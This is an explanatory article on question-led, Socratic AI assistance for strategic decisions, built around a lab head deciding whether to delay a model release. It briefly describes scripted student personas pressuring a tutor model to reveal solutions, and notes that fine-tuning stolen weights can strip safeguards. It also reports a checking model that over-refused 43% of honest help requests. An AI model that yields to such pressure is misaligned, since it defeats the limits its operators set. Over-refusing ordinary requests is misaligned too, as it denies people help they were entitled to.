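# Question-led AI assistance for decision-makers

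## What is question-led AI assistance?

Question-led AI assistance is help from an AI system that mainly asks the user questions and leaves the conclusion to them. It differs from the more familiar recommendation-led assistance, in which the system states what the user should conclude or do, with or without reasons. Question-led assistance is used mainly in tutoring, where researchers and software firms have built many versions. A few researchers have also proposed it for decision-making, and it could be used by people who make strategic decisions about AI.

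The head of an AI laboratory might ask an assistant whether to delay the release of a new model. One assistant recommends a delay, arguing that the safeguards against misuse have had little testing and that the laboratory would lose few customers by waiting briefly. Another assistant asks what she is assuming about the safeguards. She says that they will stop people from using the model to plan cyberattacks. The assistant asks why she thinks so, and she says that outside testers tried to get past the safeguards and failed. It then asks whether the testers knew how the safeguards worked, as a determined attacker might after a month of trying. She doesn't know, so she goes to find out.

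She could make the same decision after either conversation. The recommendation gives her a verdict and some reasons to weigh, while the questions give her no verdict but lead her to notice that her confidence depends on a fact she never checked.

The questions are meant to improve the decision-maker's own model, meaning the person's working account of what causes what, what is uncertain, what matters, and what would change the choice. (This is separate from the AI model awaiting release.) As part of her model, the laboratory head assumed that if attacks failed in testing, they would fail in the world, but she had not examined the condition on which this depended. A recommendation can also improve her model if she reads the reasons and works them in, but she can act on the verdict without doing so.

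In practice the two forms overlap. Park, Subramonyam and Kulkarni (2023), in *Thinking Assistants*, built chatbots that responded in different styles to the same personal dilemma, whether to put professional success or work-life balance first. The version that only asked questions replied with a single one, about which values mattered most to the user at present. Another version, which the researchers called "informed inquiry", offered some considerations and then asked which parts of the user's life were non-negotiable. This second style still counts as question-led because the user draws the conclusion, so a question-led assistant may also supply information. The sample reply from the "advice" version lists six strategies for deciding but never says which option to choose, so the study may not be a direct comparison of questions with recommendations.

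### Probing, clarifying and leading questions

A probing question, such as "What makes you think the safeguards will hold against a skilled attacker?", is meant to make the user examine or extend their own reasoning. *KnowSim* (2026), a study of how AI assistants decide how much to tell people, defines such questions narrowly in the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model) for its "Socratic" assistant. The prompt calls for questions about reasoning moves, such as connecting a concept to the problem or justifying why some element is relevant, and rules out questions that only prompt the user to recall a fact. That rule makes sense for a student with a textbook to hand, but a question's purpose seems a better guide than its form. The rule would be too strict for the laboratory head, for example, because "Did the testers know how the safeguards worked?" asks for a fact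 but also exposes an assumption.

A clarifying question is meant to tell the AI what the user wants, so that the AI can give a better answer. "Do you mean a delay for the public only, or for existing business customers too?" helps the assistant more than it helps the head. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), an experiment on clarifying questions, participants who answered them felt better understood, were more satisfied and reported less need to double-check the assistant's work, although they did not rate its responses as significantly more useful. Feeling less need to check is close to the opposite of what a probing question is meant to achieve. A finding that "questions" please users or improve answers may therefore have no bearing on whether questions improve anyone's reasoning. The literature does not always separate the two purposes. Park and colleagues, for example, describe one of their chatbots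 as asking "clarifying questions to probe" the user's characteristics.

A leading question pushes the user towards a particular answer, either through its wording or because it was chosen over other questions. "After the trouble with the last rushed launch, isn't a delay the safer course?" leads through its wording. Leading by selection is harder to spot, as in an example about a delivery app. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (Koralus, 2025), a philosophical case for AI that supports decisions through inquiry, describes a hypothetical diner in a hurry who would by habit order fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, and would stand by that choice on reflection. The app draws his attention to the day's most popular items. The prompt contains no falsehood, but it stirs a fear of missing out, which he would not endorse as a reason if he had time to think.

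By this standard, the laboratory head's second conversation is somewhat leading. Every question is about whether the safeguards might fail, and none is about the downsides of a delay. A series of probing questions can therefore steer a decision-maker toward one answer, even if each question looks balanced on its own.

### Where "Socratic" comes from

Developers often call question-led systems "Socratic", after Socrates, the Athenian philosopher who questions people about matters such as courage and piety in Plato's dialogues. John Cooper describes his method in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Socrates (469–399 BC)* (1998). The respondent states a thesis as something he knows, and Socrates asks him to clarify it and give his opinions on related matters. Socrates then argues that the thesis conflicts with something in those answers, and the respondent sees no way to deny it. This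 procedure is called *elenchus*, Greek for putting to the test or refutation. For example, Euthyphro, a religious expert, defines the pious as whatever pleases all the gods. He then accepts ideas that contradict the definition, and Socrates asks him for a new one.

Cooper points out that the last step does not follow logically. If someone holds a thesis T, grants P and Q, and P and Q together imply that T is false, then T, P and Q cannot all be true. But the contradiction doesn't show which of them to give up. Euthyphro could have kept his definition and withdrawn one of his later admissions.

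The laboratory head has the same freedom. Suppose she holds that the safeguards are adequate, but grants that no skilled attacker has tried to breach them and that adequate safeguards must have survived such an attempt. She can drop the claim of adequacy or decide that her standard was too demanding. Questions have shown her the conflict, but she needs evidence or judgement from elsewhere to resolve it. More generally, Reich (1998) says in *Confusion about the Socratic Method* that the elenchus appears to test only whether beliefs cohere, not whether they are true.

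Reich also writes that the method typically leaves people in *aporia*, or perplexity. After Socrates questions him about virtue, Meno complains that his mind and lips are numb, though he has spoken on the subject hundreds of times before large audiences. Socrates considered this progress, because a person who has lost a false certainty has a reason to start looking for the answer. He also claimed to be as ignorant as the people he questioned. Scholars disagree about whether he meant it, and Reich traces a split among Socrates' modern admirers to that puzzle, with some praising him as a man who possessed the truth and others as a man always open to inquiry.

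Modern tutoring systems keep Socrates' questions and the idea that the learner should do the work. *SocraticRepair* (2026), a paper on tutoring for programmers who are debugging, describes a Socratic tutor as one that investigates the learner's assumptions and asks the learner to reconsider their reasoning. Most systems drop Socrates' ignorance, however. In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) gave their AI tutor the problem, the correct equation and a written explanation, told it to withhold the answer, and had it guide people there through smaller questions. Educators call this scaffolding, meaning temporary support that lets someone do what they could not yet do alone. The instructions for a high-school tutor in *Learning to Prompt* (2026) likewise forbid it to reveal the answer, limit it to one question per turn, and tell it to move on only when the student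 has mastered the current concept. These tutors have also mostly dropped refutation, and they aim to end in a correct answer, whereas Socrates was content to end in perplexity.

Commercial products apply the method even less strictly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced a "Learning mode" for universities in *Introducing Claude for Education* (2025), with sample questions such as "What evidence supports your conclusion?" OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) describes a ChatGPT mode that mixes Socratic questioning with hints, explanations and quizzes, and that students can switch off mid-conversation. But a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, which began to roll out in August 2026, redirects requests for finished homework to study mode, according to OKdiario's *ChatGPT te ayuda con los deberes*.

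These tutors fit one half of Reich's split, the Socrates who knows. A strategic decision has no correct answer known in advance, so an assistant for the laboratory head would need something of the other half, the Socrates who does not know. Koralus's model is the good philosophy tutor, whose own views influence which questions come up but who does not try to convert the student. The two may still disagree at the end without either having failed. Evidence from tutors that have an answer key can show whether questions make people think, but it is much less useful for judging whether an assistant can choose good questions when it does not know where they should lead.

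### Why the format attracts interest for AI strategy

One reason for the appeal of question-led assistance is the wish that people's judgements should remain their own. A more practical reason is that strategic advice is very hard to score.

Asher and colleagues could mark an equation right or wrong as soon as a participant submitted it, but nobody can mark a laboratory's decision to delay a release that way. If no harm follows a delay, the delay may have prevented an accident or there may have been none to prevent, and if no harm follows a release, the release may have been safe or the laboratory may have been lucky. The advice compared the two options, but the laboratory sees the outcome of only the one it chose.

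Even the outcome the laboratory does see carries little information when the danger is unlikely. Suppose one adviser puts the chance of serious harm from a release at 5% and another puts it at 0.5%. The laboratory goes ahead and nothing happens. The cautious adviser gave that result a probability of 0.95 and the relaxed adviser gave it 0.995, so it favours the relaxed adviser by a factor of 0.995/0.95, or about 1.05. If releases were independent and alike, it would take about fifty harmless ones in a row to favour the relaxed adviser by ten to one, but the models, safeguards and attackers would all change over that many releases.

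Some parts of strategic advice can be scored. If the assistant predicts that a rival will release by June, decision-makers can check the prediction in June, and a record of such forecasts is worth keeping. But a system that forecasts rivals' release dates well could still weigh the harms of a release badly.

Because outcomes give so little feedback, people have to scrutinize the reasoning, and the leader's own understanding of the decision is one of the few checks left. A head who has only the verdict can accept or refuse it, but one who understands why a delay looked right can notice that the recommendation rests on an outdated test or leaves out something she cares about. Koralus raises a related worry about AI that helps with many decisions. Such an AI has a built-in picture of how the world works, and the more people see their choices through that picture, the less they learn from contact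 with reality, because they get fewer chances to think about the options it rules out.

This check is weak because a leader can understand her own reasoning thoroughly and still be wrong, just as a set of beliefs can survive Socratic cross-examination and still be false. Outside reviewers are a further safeguard, and she may need them most when she feels surest. The case for using questions in strategic decisions about AI also rests largely on argument, since Koralus offers no trial and almost no study has tested the format on such decisions.

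### Signs that a leader understands a decision

"Understanding" is a vague word, and people judge their own poorly. Three practical signs make it easier to observe.

The leader can explain her decision without the assistant. For example, she can tell her board why she chose to delay and what the best argument on the other side was. She could speak fluently about her reasons without understanding them, as Meno did about virtue, so a listener should interrupt and ask how one reason bears on another.

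She can also say what would change the decision. "I would release if testers with full knowledge of the safeguards spent a month on them and failed" is a good answer because it names an observation and ties it to a choice. This sign is related to a condition that Koralus calls erotetic equilibrium, after the Greek word for questioning. A judgement is in equilibrium if the person would still hold it whichever questions they took up from an appropriate range. A judgement can be stable in this way and still allow the decision to change, as long as it includes its conditions. The head can keep her rule about the testers through every question her colleagues ask, and a single test result can still change her decision from delay to release.

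The most demanding sign is that she can handle a changed case without the AI. Psychologists call this transfer, which means applying what one has learned to a problem that differs from the ones practised. Khan Academy, the educational non-profit behind the AI tutor Khanmigo, tracks something similar called next-item correctness, which AI Central's *The summer of the AI tutor* (2026) explains as whether a student who has had AI help can solve the next problem independently. For the laboratory head, the next problem might be a model that outsiders can download and run themselves, so that the laboratory cannot withdraw it if the safeguards fail. That case has no answer key, but an observer can still see whether she notices that mistakes can no longer be undone, and whether she works out for herself which of her earlier reasons now matter more.

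## How does an assistant decide what to ask?

A question-led assistant can run a session in six steps. It draws out the leader's current view, restates it as a written model of claims and the links between them, finds the claim on which the choice depends, asks about that claim, updates the model and, at some point, stops. Developers have built systems that carry out some of these steps, mostly for students, customers or people facing personal decisions. Combining all six for a strategic decision is still a proposal.

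### One session, step by step

The laboratory head tells the assistant that she means to release the new model next week. The assistant asks her to set out her reasons in her own words and doesn't give its own view, because whatever she writes after hearing it may be partly the assistant's. In *Reflecti-Mate* (Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2026), a study of a chatbot for people facing big life decisions, users also start by writing down their thoughts unaided, and the chatbot asks questions only once they have nothing to add. MIT Sloan's *This AI tool helps you ask better questions, get more authentic results* describes the Question Burst Catalyst, a tool for executives that has users write their own questions about a problem before the AI contributes any.

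An assistant's first question should be about the decision at hand rather than the decision-maker in general. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), 46 adults spent an hour with an AI interviewer that covered fixed psychological topics, then answered 25 dilemmas. The interviews captured their personality traits but did not reliably improve predictions of their choices. Follow-up questions adapted to each person were no better than fixed ones for predicting choices.

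Next, the assistant writes the head's view out as separate claims:

- Outside testers tried to get past the safeguards and failed.
- Because of that, the safeguards will very probably hold against real attackers.
- If they hold, the release will bring in customers.
- If they fail, the harm will far outweigh that gain.
- A delay would lose a few customers and carry little risk.

*HugAgent* (2025), a benchmark for simulating how individual people reason, includes a chatbot that asks open-ended questions, picks out the concepts in the answers, and asks more questions to learn which concepts the person thinks cause which. It builds a network in which each link has a direction of effect, a confidence score and a record of the answer it came from. The score depends partly on how explicitly the person used causal language, so someone who talks emphatically could end up with stronger links than her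 evidence supports.

For that reason, the head should check the list before the assistant relies on it. The Question Burst Catalyst shows users its restatement of their problem and lets them accept or change it. In MIT Sloan's example, the tool cut a 49-word problem statement to 18 words, and a summary that short can easily leave out a condition.

The assistant then looks for a claim that could plausibly be false and would change the head's choice if it were. It supposes each claim false in turn and works out whether she would still release. If a delay would lose many customers, she would release with more conviction. If the release would bring in no customers, she would wait, but this is unlikely because she has signed orders for it. If the safeguards were likely to fail, she would also wait, and her confidence in them rests on a single round of tests, so the assistant asks about the safeguards.

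So the assistant asks whether the testers knew how the safeguards worked. When the head says she doesn't know, the assistant updates the list. The tests now support the narrower claim that the safeguards hold against attackers who know little about them. The head lowers her confidence that they will hold against everyone. The assistant then repeats the search on the new list, looking for mistaken claims that favour a delay as well as those that favour a release.

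Systems differ in how they decide when to stop asking questions. Reflecti-Mate lets users decide for themselves after at least ten turns. The chatbot in *HugAgent* stops when no new concepts appear, when the lines of reasoning converge, or when further answers add too little information. For the head, it makes sense to stop when no answer she could give would change her choice, or when the next answer has to come from outside the conversation. In this example, the session ends with her phoning the testers.

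### The release decision in numbers

With a few numbers, the assistant can calculate which claim the decision depends on. The numbers below are invented, and higher numbers are better for everyone the head cares about.

| | Safeguards hold | Safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | +10 | −40 |
| Delay | +4 | +4 |

Let p be the probability that the safeguards hold. Releasing is worth 10p − 40(1 − p) on average, which simplifies to 50p − 40. Delaying is worth 4 whatever happens. Releasing is better only if 50p − 40 > 4, or p > 0.88.

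The head begins at p = 0.95. Releasing is worth 7.5 and delaying is worth 4, so she should release. After the question about the testers, she lowers p to 0.80. That reduces the value of releasing to 0, so she should delay. She still thinks the safeguards will probably hold, but 80% is too low when a failure loses four times as much as a success gains.

The threshold depends on the payoffs, which are her judgements too. If she rates a failure at −100 instead of −40, p must exceed about 0.945, so her original estimate of 0.95 is only just enough. Asking her how bad a failure would be might therefore matter as much as asking about the testers.

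We can use the same numbers to calculate how much it is worth to find out more before choosing, which decision theorists call the value of information. *Value of Information* (2026) applies this idea to AI agents that question their users. It defines a question's value as the expected worth of the decision after the answer, minus the worth of deciding now. The agent subtracts a penalty for asking from each question's value and asks the question with the highest result. It has no reason to ask if every result is negative.

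The upper limit is the value of perfect information, meaning an answer that settles the matter for certain. If the head knew that the safeguards would hold, she would release and get 10, and if she knew that they would fail, she would delay and get 4. Before hearing the answer, she can expect 10p + 4(1 − p), or 4 + 6p. To get the value of the answer, subtract the worth of her best choice without it:

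- At p = 0.95, perfect information is worth 9.7 − 7.5 = 2.2.
- At p = 0.80, it is worth 8.8 − 4 = 4.8.

In general, the value is 6p when p is below the threshold and 44(1 − p) when it is above. It peaks at 5.28 when p is 0.88 and the options look equally good to her. It then falls quickly as she becomes surer of the safeguards, reaching 0.44 at p = 0.99.

Overconfidence therefore makes further questions look less worthwhile than they are. Suppose the evidence justifies a probability of 0.80 but the head believes 0.95. She would value a perfect answer at 2.2, but would value it at 4.8 if she were well calibrated. Her real gain would be 8.8, because without the answer she would release, which has an expected value of 0 at the justified probability, and with it she could expect 8.8. An assistant that takes p from her and calculates correctly will make the same mistake, so it should ask what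 evidence supports a confident estimate even when the formula gives a low value for the question.

Real tests are imperfect, which lowers their value. A new round of attacks by testers who know the safeguards well might expose the flaw 80% of the time if the safeguards are going to fail, and raise a false alarm 10% of the time if they are going to hold. At p = 0.80, the safeguards pass with probability 0.76 (0.72 when they will hold and 0.04 when they won't). The head releases after a pass and delays after an alarm, so her expected payoff is 0.72 × 10 − 0.04 × 40 + 0.24 × 4 = 6.56, which is 2.56 more than if she delayed without testing. At p = 0.95, the gain over releasing without testing is only 1.19. If running the round reduced her payoff by 2, she would order it at p = 0.80 but not at p = 0.95.

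By this measure, a question is worth nothing if its possible answers could only move p from 0.95 to 0.90 or 0.99, because she would release in either case. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a framework for AI agents that act on a user's behalf, gives the general rule that an answer cannot have positive information value unless it changes beliefs, permissions or the worth of later actions. The rule is too narrow for an assistant that is also meant to improve the head's understanding. A question that helps her explain a release to her board may be worth asking even if it doesn't change her choice.

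The formula also misses part of what a probing question does. It assumes that the answer provides new information, and that the average of the possible updated estimates, weighted by their likelihood, equals the current estimate. At p = 0.80, for example, the new round of attacks will either raise p to about 0.95 or lower it to about 0.33, and the weighted average is still 0.80. But the question about the testers lowered p from 0.95 to 0.80 without any new test, because it made the head notice that a fact she had relied on was missing. Had she already thought through everything she knew, the question would not have changed her estimate. The assistant can calculate from her numbers which uncertainty is worth resolving, but it can't use them to find gaps in her reasoning.

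### Rules and scores in Reflecti-Mate and PROBE

Most existing systems don't calculate the value of a question, and the simplest rely on a prompt. Tarvirdians and colleagues built two versions of Reflecti-Mate, and the baseline follows one set of instructions. Each turn, it must ask a single short, clear and neutral question related to the decision and to what the user has already said. It must not lead the user, combine two questions, or suggest new perspectives. If a user asks for advice, it says that it can't give any.

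These rules are meant to prevent the leading questions described earlier, but they conflict with the prompt's instruction to explore things the user may have overlooked. A question usually has to mention an overlooked point to bring it to the user's attention. For example, "Did the testers know how the safeguards worked?" raises a consideration that the head never mentioned, so the rules, read strictly, would forbid it. The agent could ask "Is there anything about the tests you haven't considered?" without breaking the rules, but she would probably say no.

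The other version of Reflecti-Mate keeps a written profile of the user's thoughts. It sorts them into internal ones (feelings and values), external ones (facts, constraints and other people) and experiential ones (what happened before), with a category for the rest. It records any reasons or details the user gave for each thought, called elaborations. A thought's depth is one plus its number of elaborations, and a category's score is the sum of the depths of its thoughts. If the head gave three external thoughts with two elaborations each, the external category would score 9, with an average depth of 3. A single remark about her nerves, with no elaborations, would give the internal category a score of 1, and the experiential category would score 0.

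On each turn, the agent randomly chooses whether to broaden or deepen the conversation, with a fixed probability of broadening. To broaden, it asks the head a prepared question from a neglected category, such as what past experience has taught her. To deepen, it writes a follow-up about a thought she has barely explained, giving lower priority to thoughts that drew little response before. It updates the profile after every reply.

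The scoring resembles PROBE, a framework that the same group introduced a year earlier in *Reflection Before Action* (Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2025). Human coders use PROBE to score what people write before a decision. They assign each thought to one of seven categories: belief, awareness of difficulties, experience, feeling, intention, insight drawn from experience, and alternative perspective. Breadth is the number of categories that appear, and depth is the share of thoughts that the writer elaborated. The coders agreed fairly well (kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.69 to 0.79). PROBE doesn't ask questions itself, but the researchers suggest that a future agent could use the scores to choose them, for instance by asking about likely difficulties when someone has mostly stated beliefs.

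These scores measure how much a person has considered, not whether they have found what the decision depends on. The head could cover all seven categories, give reasons for everything, and still never ask who the testers were. PROBE also weights every category equally, which its developers acknowledge as a limitation. For a strategic decision, a coverage score would work best as a check for neglected areas, and the assistant would still have to ask which gap could change the choice.

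### Expert knowledge behind the questions

An assistant has to know that safeguards often fail against people who understand them before it can ask about the testers. Park and colleagues wrote this kind of knowledge into the prompt for one of their Thinking Assistants. The chatbot that only asked questions had instructions to give no information and to reply with a reaction of under four words followed by an open question. The "informed inquiry" chatbot also had a summary of what professional consultants know about work and family, such as how strain in one spills over into the other, and instructions to ask what a consultant might ask.

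The researchers also built Gradschool.chat, an assistant for people choosing a research direction. They gathered material from professors' web pages, lab manuals and grant proposals, and had GPT-4 draft answers to six questions about how each professor works and mentors students. The professors then corrected and approved the drafts. The system first classifies each message from the user. If the user is describing their own interests, the system uses a "probing" prompt to reply with feedback and a question that the professor might ask. If the user wants facts about the professor, it uses an "answering" prompt to provide them. A second chatbot, the "safety bot", corrects mistakes about critical matters such as whether students may contact the professor directly.

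A laboratory could do the same with notes from security testers, lawyers and people who have run earlier launches. But an expert's notes also reflect what that expert thinks is important. An assistant given only security testers' notes would ask mostly about attacks, and might never ask what customers lose during a delay. It would be better to use notes from people who disagree about the release, and to show the laboratory's head whose notes each question came from.

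### Stopping a tutor from giving the answer away

An assistant can stop following the rules in its prompt when a user pressures it. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (Pisan, 2026) presents a tutor for university programming courses that can solve the exercises it helps with. Students know this and some demand the solution, so a separate supervisor enforces the rules.

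The supervisor uses eight levels of help. At the lowest level, the tutor only encourages the student. At higher levels it asks a leading question about the next step, then describes the approach in words, and at the highest it shows the full solution. Before each reply, a component written in ordinary code sets the highest level allowed, based on the student's record of progress. Students who have mastered less get more help. The component never reads the student's messages, so students can't raise the limit by asking for more help. A detector then removes any solution code from the reply, and on risky turns a separate language model checks the draft against the limit and can send it back for revision.

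Pisan tuned the system on scripted personas, including a student who keeps demanding the code and one who claims that a teaching assistant has allowed it, but has not yet tested it on real students. The tutor stayed within its limit on about 77% of turns at first and on all of them by the final run, though each run had only about two dozen turns. In the later failures, the tutor held back the code but named the exact bug, which gave the student the answer anyway. The checking model was also too strict in early runs, when it sent back 43% of the tutor's replies to students who were honestly asking for help.

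A similar supervisor could stop the head's assistant from stating a recommendation, but recommendations would be harder to detect than solution code, which has a form that a program can recognise. The assistant could imply a recommendation with a leading question, and no simple detector would catch that.

### What models ask by default

Any prompt or supervisor has to work with a model that already tends to ask certain kinds of questions. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) classified questions that language models asked people in real conversations. Many served to get a task done or keep the conversation going. Of those that showed curiosity, most asked for missing information, asked about causes or explored a topic. Questions that invited reflection, another person's perspective or a counterfactual were consistently rarer. The sample includes old models such as GPT-4 and Vicuna-13b,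 so newer ones may behave differently.

Powerful Problem Solving's *Don't let your LLM drive* (2026) reports a late 2025 test in which 13 models each completed an executive self-assessment 200 times, dividing 100 points among five types of question. Compared with 1,674 executives, every model gave fewer points to "productive" questions (roughly, "now what?"), and all but one gave more to "interpretive" questions ("so what?"). The models' answers also varied less than the executives' in 88% of the comparisons. These are stated preferences, which may not match what the models ask in conversation.

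If the habits carry over to strategy sessions, an assistant with a loose prompt would ask the head for more detail about the tests and seldom ask, "What would you do if you learned nothing from the tests?" The answer to that counterfactual question would show whether the head's choice depends on the tests. A developer would probably have to request such questions explicitly.

### Choosing questions without an answer key

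The main technical difference between a tutor and a strategy assistant is that the tutor usually has the correct answer. Pisan, for example, defined each level of the ladder by how much of the solution it reveals. The tutor can compare the student's work with the solution, find the first point where they differ, and ask about it. The head's assistant has no solution to compare her reasoning with, so it has to choose questions based on what could change her decision.

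Some recent systems choose questions in roughly this way. *LAVOIR* (2026) routes customer messages to the right team. For one request about a return, it asks about the seller and then about the problem, but skips three other questions because their answers would not change where the request goes. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) estimates a question's value by simulation. The agent guesses what the user might want, simulates the user's reply, updates its beliefs and scores the action it would then take.

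These, however, are clarifying questions about what the user wants, which the user can answer. Neither the head nor the assistant knows whether the safeguards will hold. If the assistant simulates the answer to a question about attackers, the result depends on its own beliefs about attackers, which may be wrong. Someone also has to judge what is worth knowing. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026), which simulates how models' preferences shape a series of questions, uses the model that asks as the judge, and notes that other people may be the ones who value the information. In a strategy session the head should be the judge, which is one reason to write down her claims and payoffs first.

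People have identified decisive questions about AI without knowing the correct answers. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues asked 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters (generalists with excellent forecasting records) what would significantly change their views on AI risk, and wrote 75 forecasting questions based on the replies. To score the questions, eight superforecasters estimated how much each possible answer would change their probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. On average, the questions that resolve in 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the project. Because the scores are based on eight people's beliefs about a distant outcome, they measure how much the answers would change minds, but not whether those changes would make people's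 views more accurate. The interviewers were also human, and an AI might do the job less well.

The best questions also depend on whose mind they are meant to change. FRI's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* compared people worried about AI with sceptics, and found that the two groups' most informative questions were fairly distinct. The worried group's questions tended to be about research on making AI systems do what people intend, while the sceptics' tended to be about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harm. A fixed list of important questions about AI would therefore suit some leaders much better than others. If the laboratory head doubts that anyone would use her model for an attack, learning what the testers knew may not change her mind at all, so the assistant should ask what evidence of misuse would change it.

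## Why might questions serve a decision-maker better than advice?

The assistant could have told the laboratory head to find out whether the testers knew how the safeguards worked. Leading her there with questions takes longer, but it might be worth the time for two reasons. She may learn more by working the point out herself, and the decision may remain more fully hers. Psychologists have tested the first claim in experiments, mostly on students. The second is a philosophical argument about who controls a person's judgement.

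### Learning by explaining

Self-explanation means explaining something to oneself in one's own words. In *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding* (1994), Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues gave 24 eighth-graders a 101-sentence passage about the human circulatory system. Fourteen of them had to explain each sentence after reading it, and at 22 points an experimenter also asked what some part of the system was for. The other ten read the passage twice without prompts.

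Test scores rose by 32 percentage points in the prompted group and 22 in the other group. On the harder questions, the gains were 22.6 and 12.5 points. One of the harder questions asked why the vein from the lungs to the heart has no valve, which the passage never explains. Students had to work out that the lungs are close to the heart, so the blood arrives with enough pressure not to flow backwards.

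Explaining seems to help because texts leave out many of the links between facts. One student read that the septum, a wall of tissue, divides the heart into two sides that pump blood to different places, and added that the septum keeps the blood from mixing. The researchers also reconstructed each student's mental model of how blood circulates. The four students who explained the most all ended with a correct model, while many of the unprompted students did not. A question-led assistant is meant to improve a similar kind of mental model in a leader.

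The experiment was small, and the second reading did not even out study time as the researchers intended. The prompted students spent an average of 2 hours 5 minutes on the passage, compared with 1 hour 6 minutes for the others, so some of their advantage may have come from the extra time.

Later research suggests that the effect is real but smaller when the alternative is a good explanation. *Inducing self-explanation* (Bisra, 2020) reprints a 2018 meta-analysis by Bisra and colleagues that pooled 69 comparisons from 64 reports. People told or prompted to explain material to themselves outscored the rest by an average of 0.55 standard deviations (SD measures how widely scores spread, and 0.2 SD is usually called small). Their advantage was 0.67 SD over people who got no extra explanation, but 0.35 SD over people who got a ready-made one. The 0.35 SD figure is the closer guide to questions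 versus advice, because both groups got help, and it suggests that a ready-made explanation delivers perhaps half of the benefit of self-explanation.

Most of the pooled studies didn't report how long each group spent, so time could explain part of the remaining gain. One study gave the comparison group extra practice problems to fill the time and found little difference between the groups. Rittle-Johnson, Durkin and Loehr (2017), in *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning*, pooled the mathematics studies and found small to moderate gains straight after the lesson, but called for more research in real classrooms.

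Some prompts also seem to work better than others. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023), a research summary for teachers, breaks down the 2018 results by what learners were prompted to do. The table's examples are invented to fit the release decision.

| The prompt asks for | Example | Effect (SD) | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The meaning of a concept | "What would count as an adequate safeguard?" | 0.87 | 13 |
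| An explanation of some material | "What does the testers' report mean, in your own words?" | 0.68 | 12 |
| Reasons for a choice | "Why release now?" | 0.42 | 20 |
| An account of one's own thinking | "How did you go about reaching this view?" | 0.19 | 3 |

The bottom figure could easily be due to chance. Only the difference between the top and bottom rows was statistically reliable, so the order of the four rows is weak evidence at best. Still, the standard question in Socratic software, "What makes you think so?", belongs in the third row.

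Bisra also ran an online experiment with 126 people who read short texts. Those given general prompts to explain what they had read did better on short-answer questions than those given prompts about specific content or no prompts. A specific question may draw the reader's attention to the point its writer had in mind and away from what the reader hasn't understood. This could be a problem for an assistant that asks directly about the claim on which a choice depends. It could first ask the head to explain the whole test report, and bring up the testers' knowledge only if she leaves it out.

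A larger difficulty in applying these findings to strategy is that the learners had correct material in front of them. Chi and colleagues even let students consult the passage during the final test. The head has no such text for her decision. The research therefore supports an assistant that gives her reliable information and asks her to explain how it bears on the release, but it offers much less support for one that only asks questions.

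### Noticing a gap in one's own understanding

Explaining can also show people that they understand less than they thought. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate their understanding of how various things work, write a detailed explanation of some of them, and then rate themselves again. The second ratings were consistently lower. The researchers called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth.

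The illusion is fairly specific. According to *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* (Mills and Keil, 2004), adults judge their knowledge of facts, procedures and stories much more accurately than their ability to explain how something works. The head can probably tell whether she remembers the date of the last launch. She is more likely to overrate her understanding of how the safeguards stop an attack. The question "What happens between an attacker's request and the model's refusal?" would test that understanding.

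Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) reported in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* that noticing the gap changes what people think should be done. After people tried to explain in detail how complex policies work, they rated their understanding lower and their opinions became more moderate. People who instead listed reasons for their opinions did not become more moderate. In a third experiment, explaining how a policy works also made people less willing to give money to a political cause.

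The change in opinion has not replicated well. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, repeated two of the original experiments in three studies of 306, 405 and 343 people, with the methods registered in advance. People again reported less understanding after explaining a policy, but their positions were just as extreme as before. FORRT's *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, a page that logs attempts to replicate the 2013 paper, also lists an attempt by Walker and colleagues (2023) and marks both as failed. In the Walker study, positions were more extreme when people articulated their understanding.

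A "how" question may make the laboratory head feel less sure that she understands the safeguards, but it is less certain that she will then reconsider the release. She could admit that she can't explain the safeguards and release the model anyway, perhaps because she trusts her engineers. After she admits this, the assistant has to suggest something she can do about it, such as calling the testers.

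These studies are also a reason to be careful about asking "why". Crawford and Ruscio reproduced an older finding that people who justify a belief come to hold it more strongly. An assistant that keeps asking the head why she favours a release could therefore harden her view while appearing to examine it. "How would that work?" seems a safer question, although nobody has compared the two on decisions like hers.

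Even a successful replication would not have shown whether people's judgement had improved. The experiments measured how extreme opinions were, and an extreme opinion can be correct. For example, if the safeguards are plainly broken, the head should firmly oppose release.

### Questions that a novice cannot answer

The best-known case against teaching by questions comes from research on cognitive load, the demand a task places on working memory. Kirschner, Sweller and Clark (2006), in *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work*, note that people can think about only a few new items at once. Experts get around this limit by recognising patterns stored in long-term memory, so a dozen details count as one item. Novices don't have these patterns yet, so when they can't answer a question, searching for a way forward uses up the attention they need for learning. Kirschner and colleagues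 conclude that novices learn more from explicit instruction, such as studying problems with the full solution written out, but expect this advantage to shrink once learners know enough to guide themselves.

Suppose the laboratory head came from sales and is new to the technical side. The assistant asks, "Would the safeguards survive fine-tuning if someone stole the weights?" She doesn't know either term, so she spends her effort on decoding the question and has little left for the decision. It would be better to explain first that the weights are the numbers that make up the model, and that a thief could use them to fine-tune the model, or train it further, which can remove safeguards. Then the assistant can ask what this implies for her security plans and leave the conclusion to her.

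Kirschner and colleagues object to asking people to find out for themselves what someone could have told them. This conflicts less with the self-explanation research than it first seems, because Chi and colleagues gave their students a well-written textbook passage on how the heart works and asked them to explain it.

Deciding how much to tell is difficult, however. In a study by Schworm and Renkl (2006), discussed in a review by Bisra and colleagues, learners who got only self-explanation prompts outperformed those who could also call up a written explanation. Schworm and Renkl suspected that having the explanation available made learners put in less effort. A leader who can ask for the answer at any time may also try less hard.

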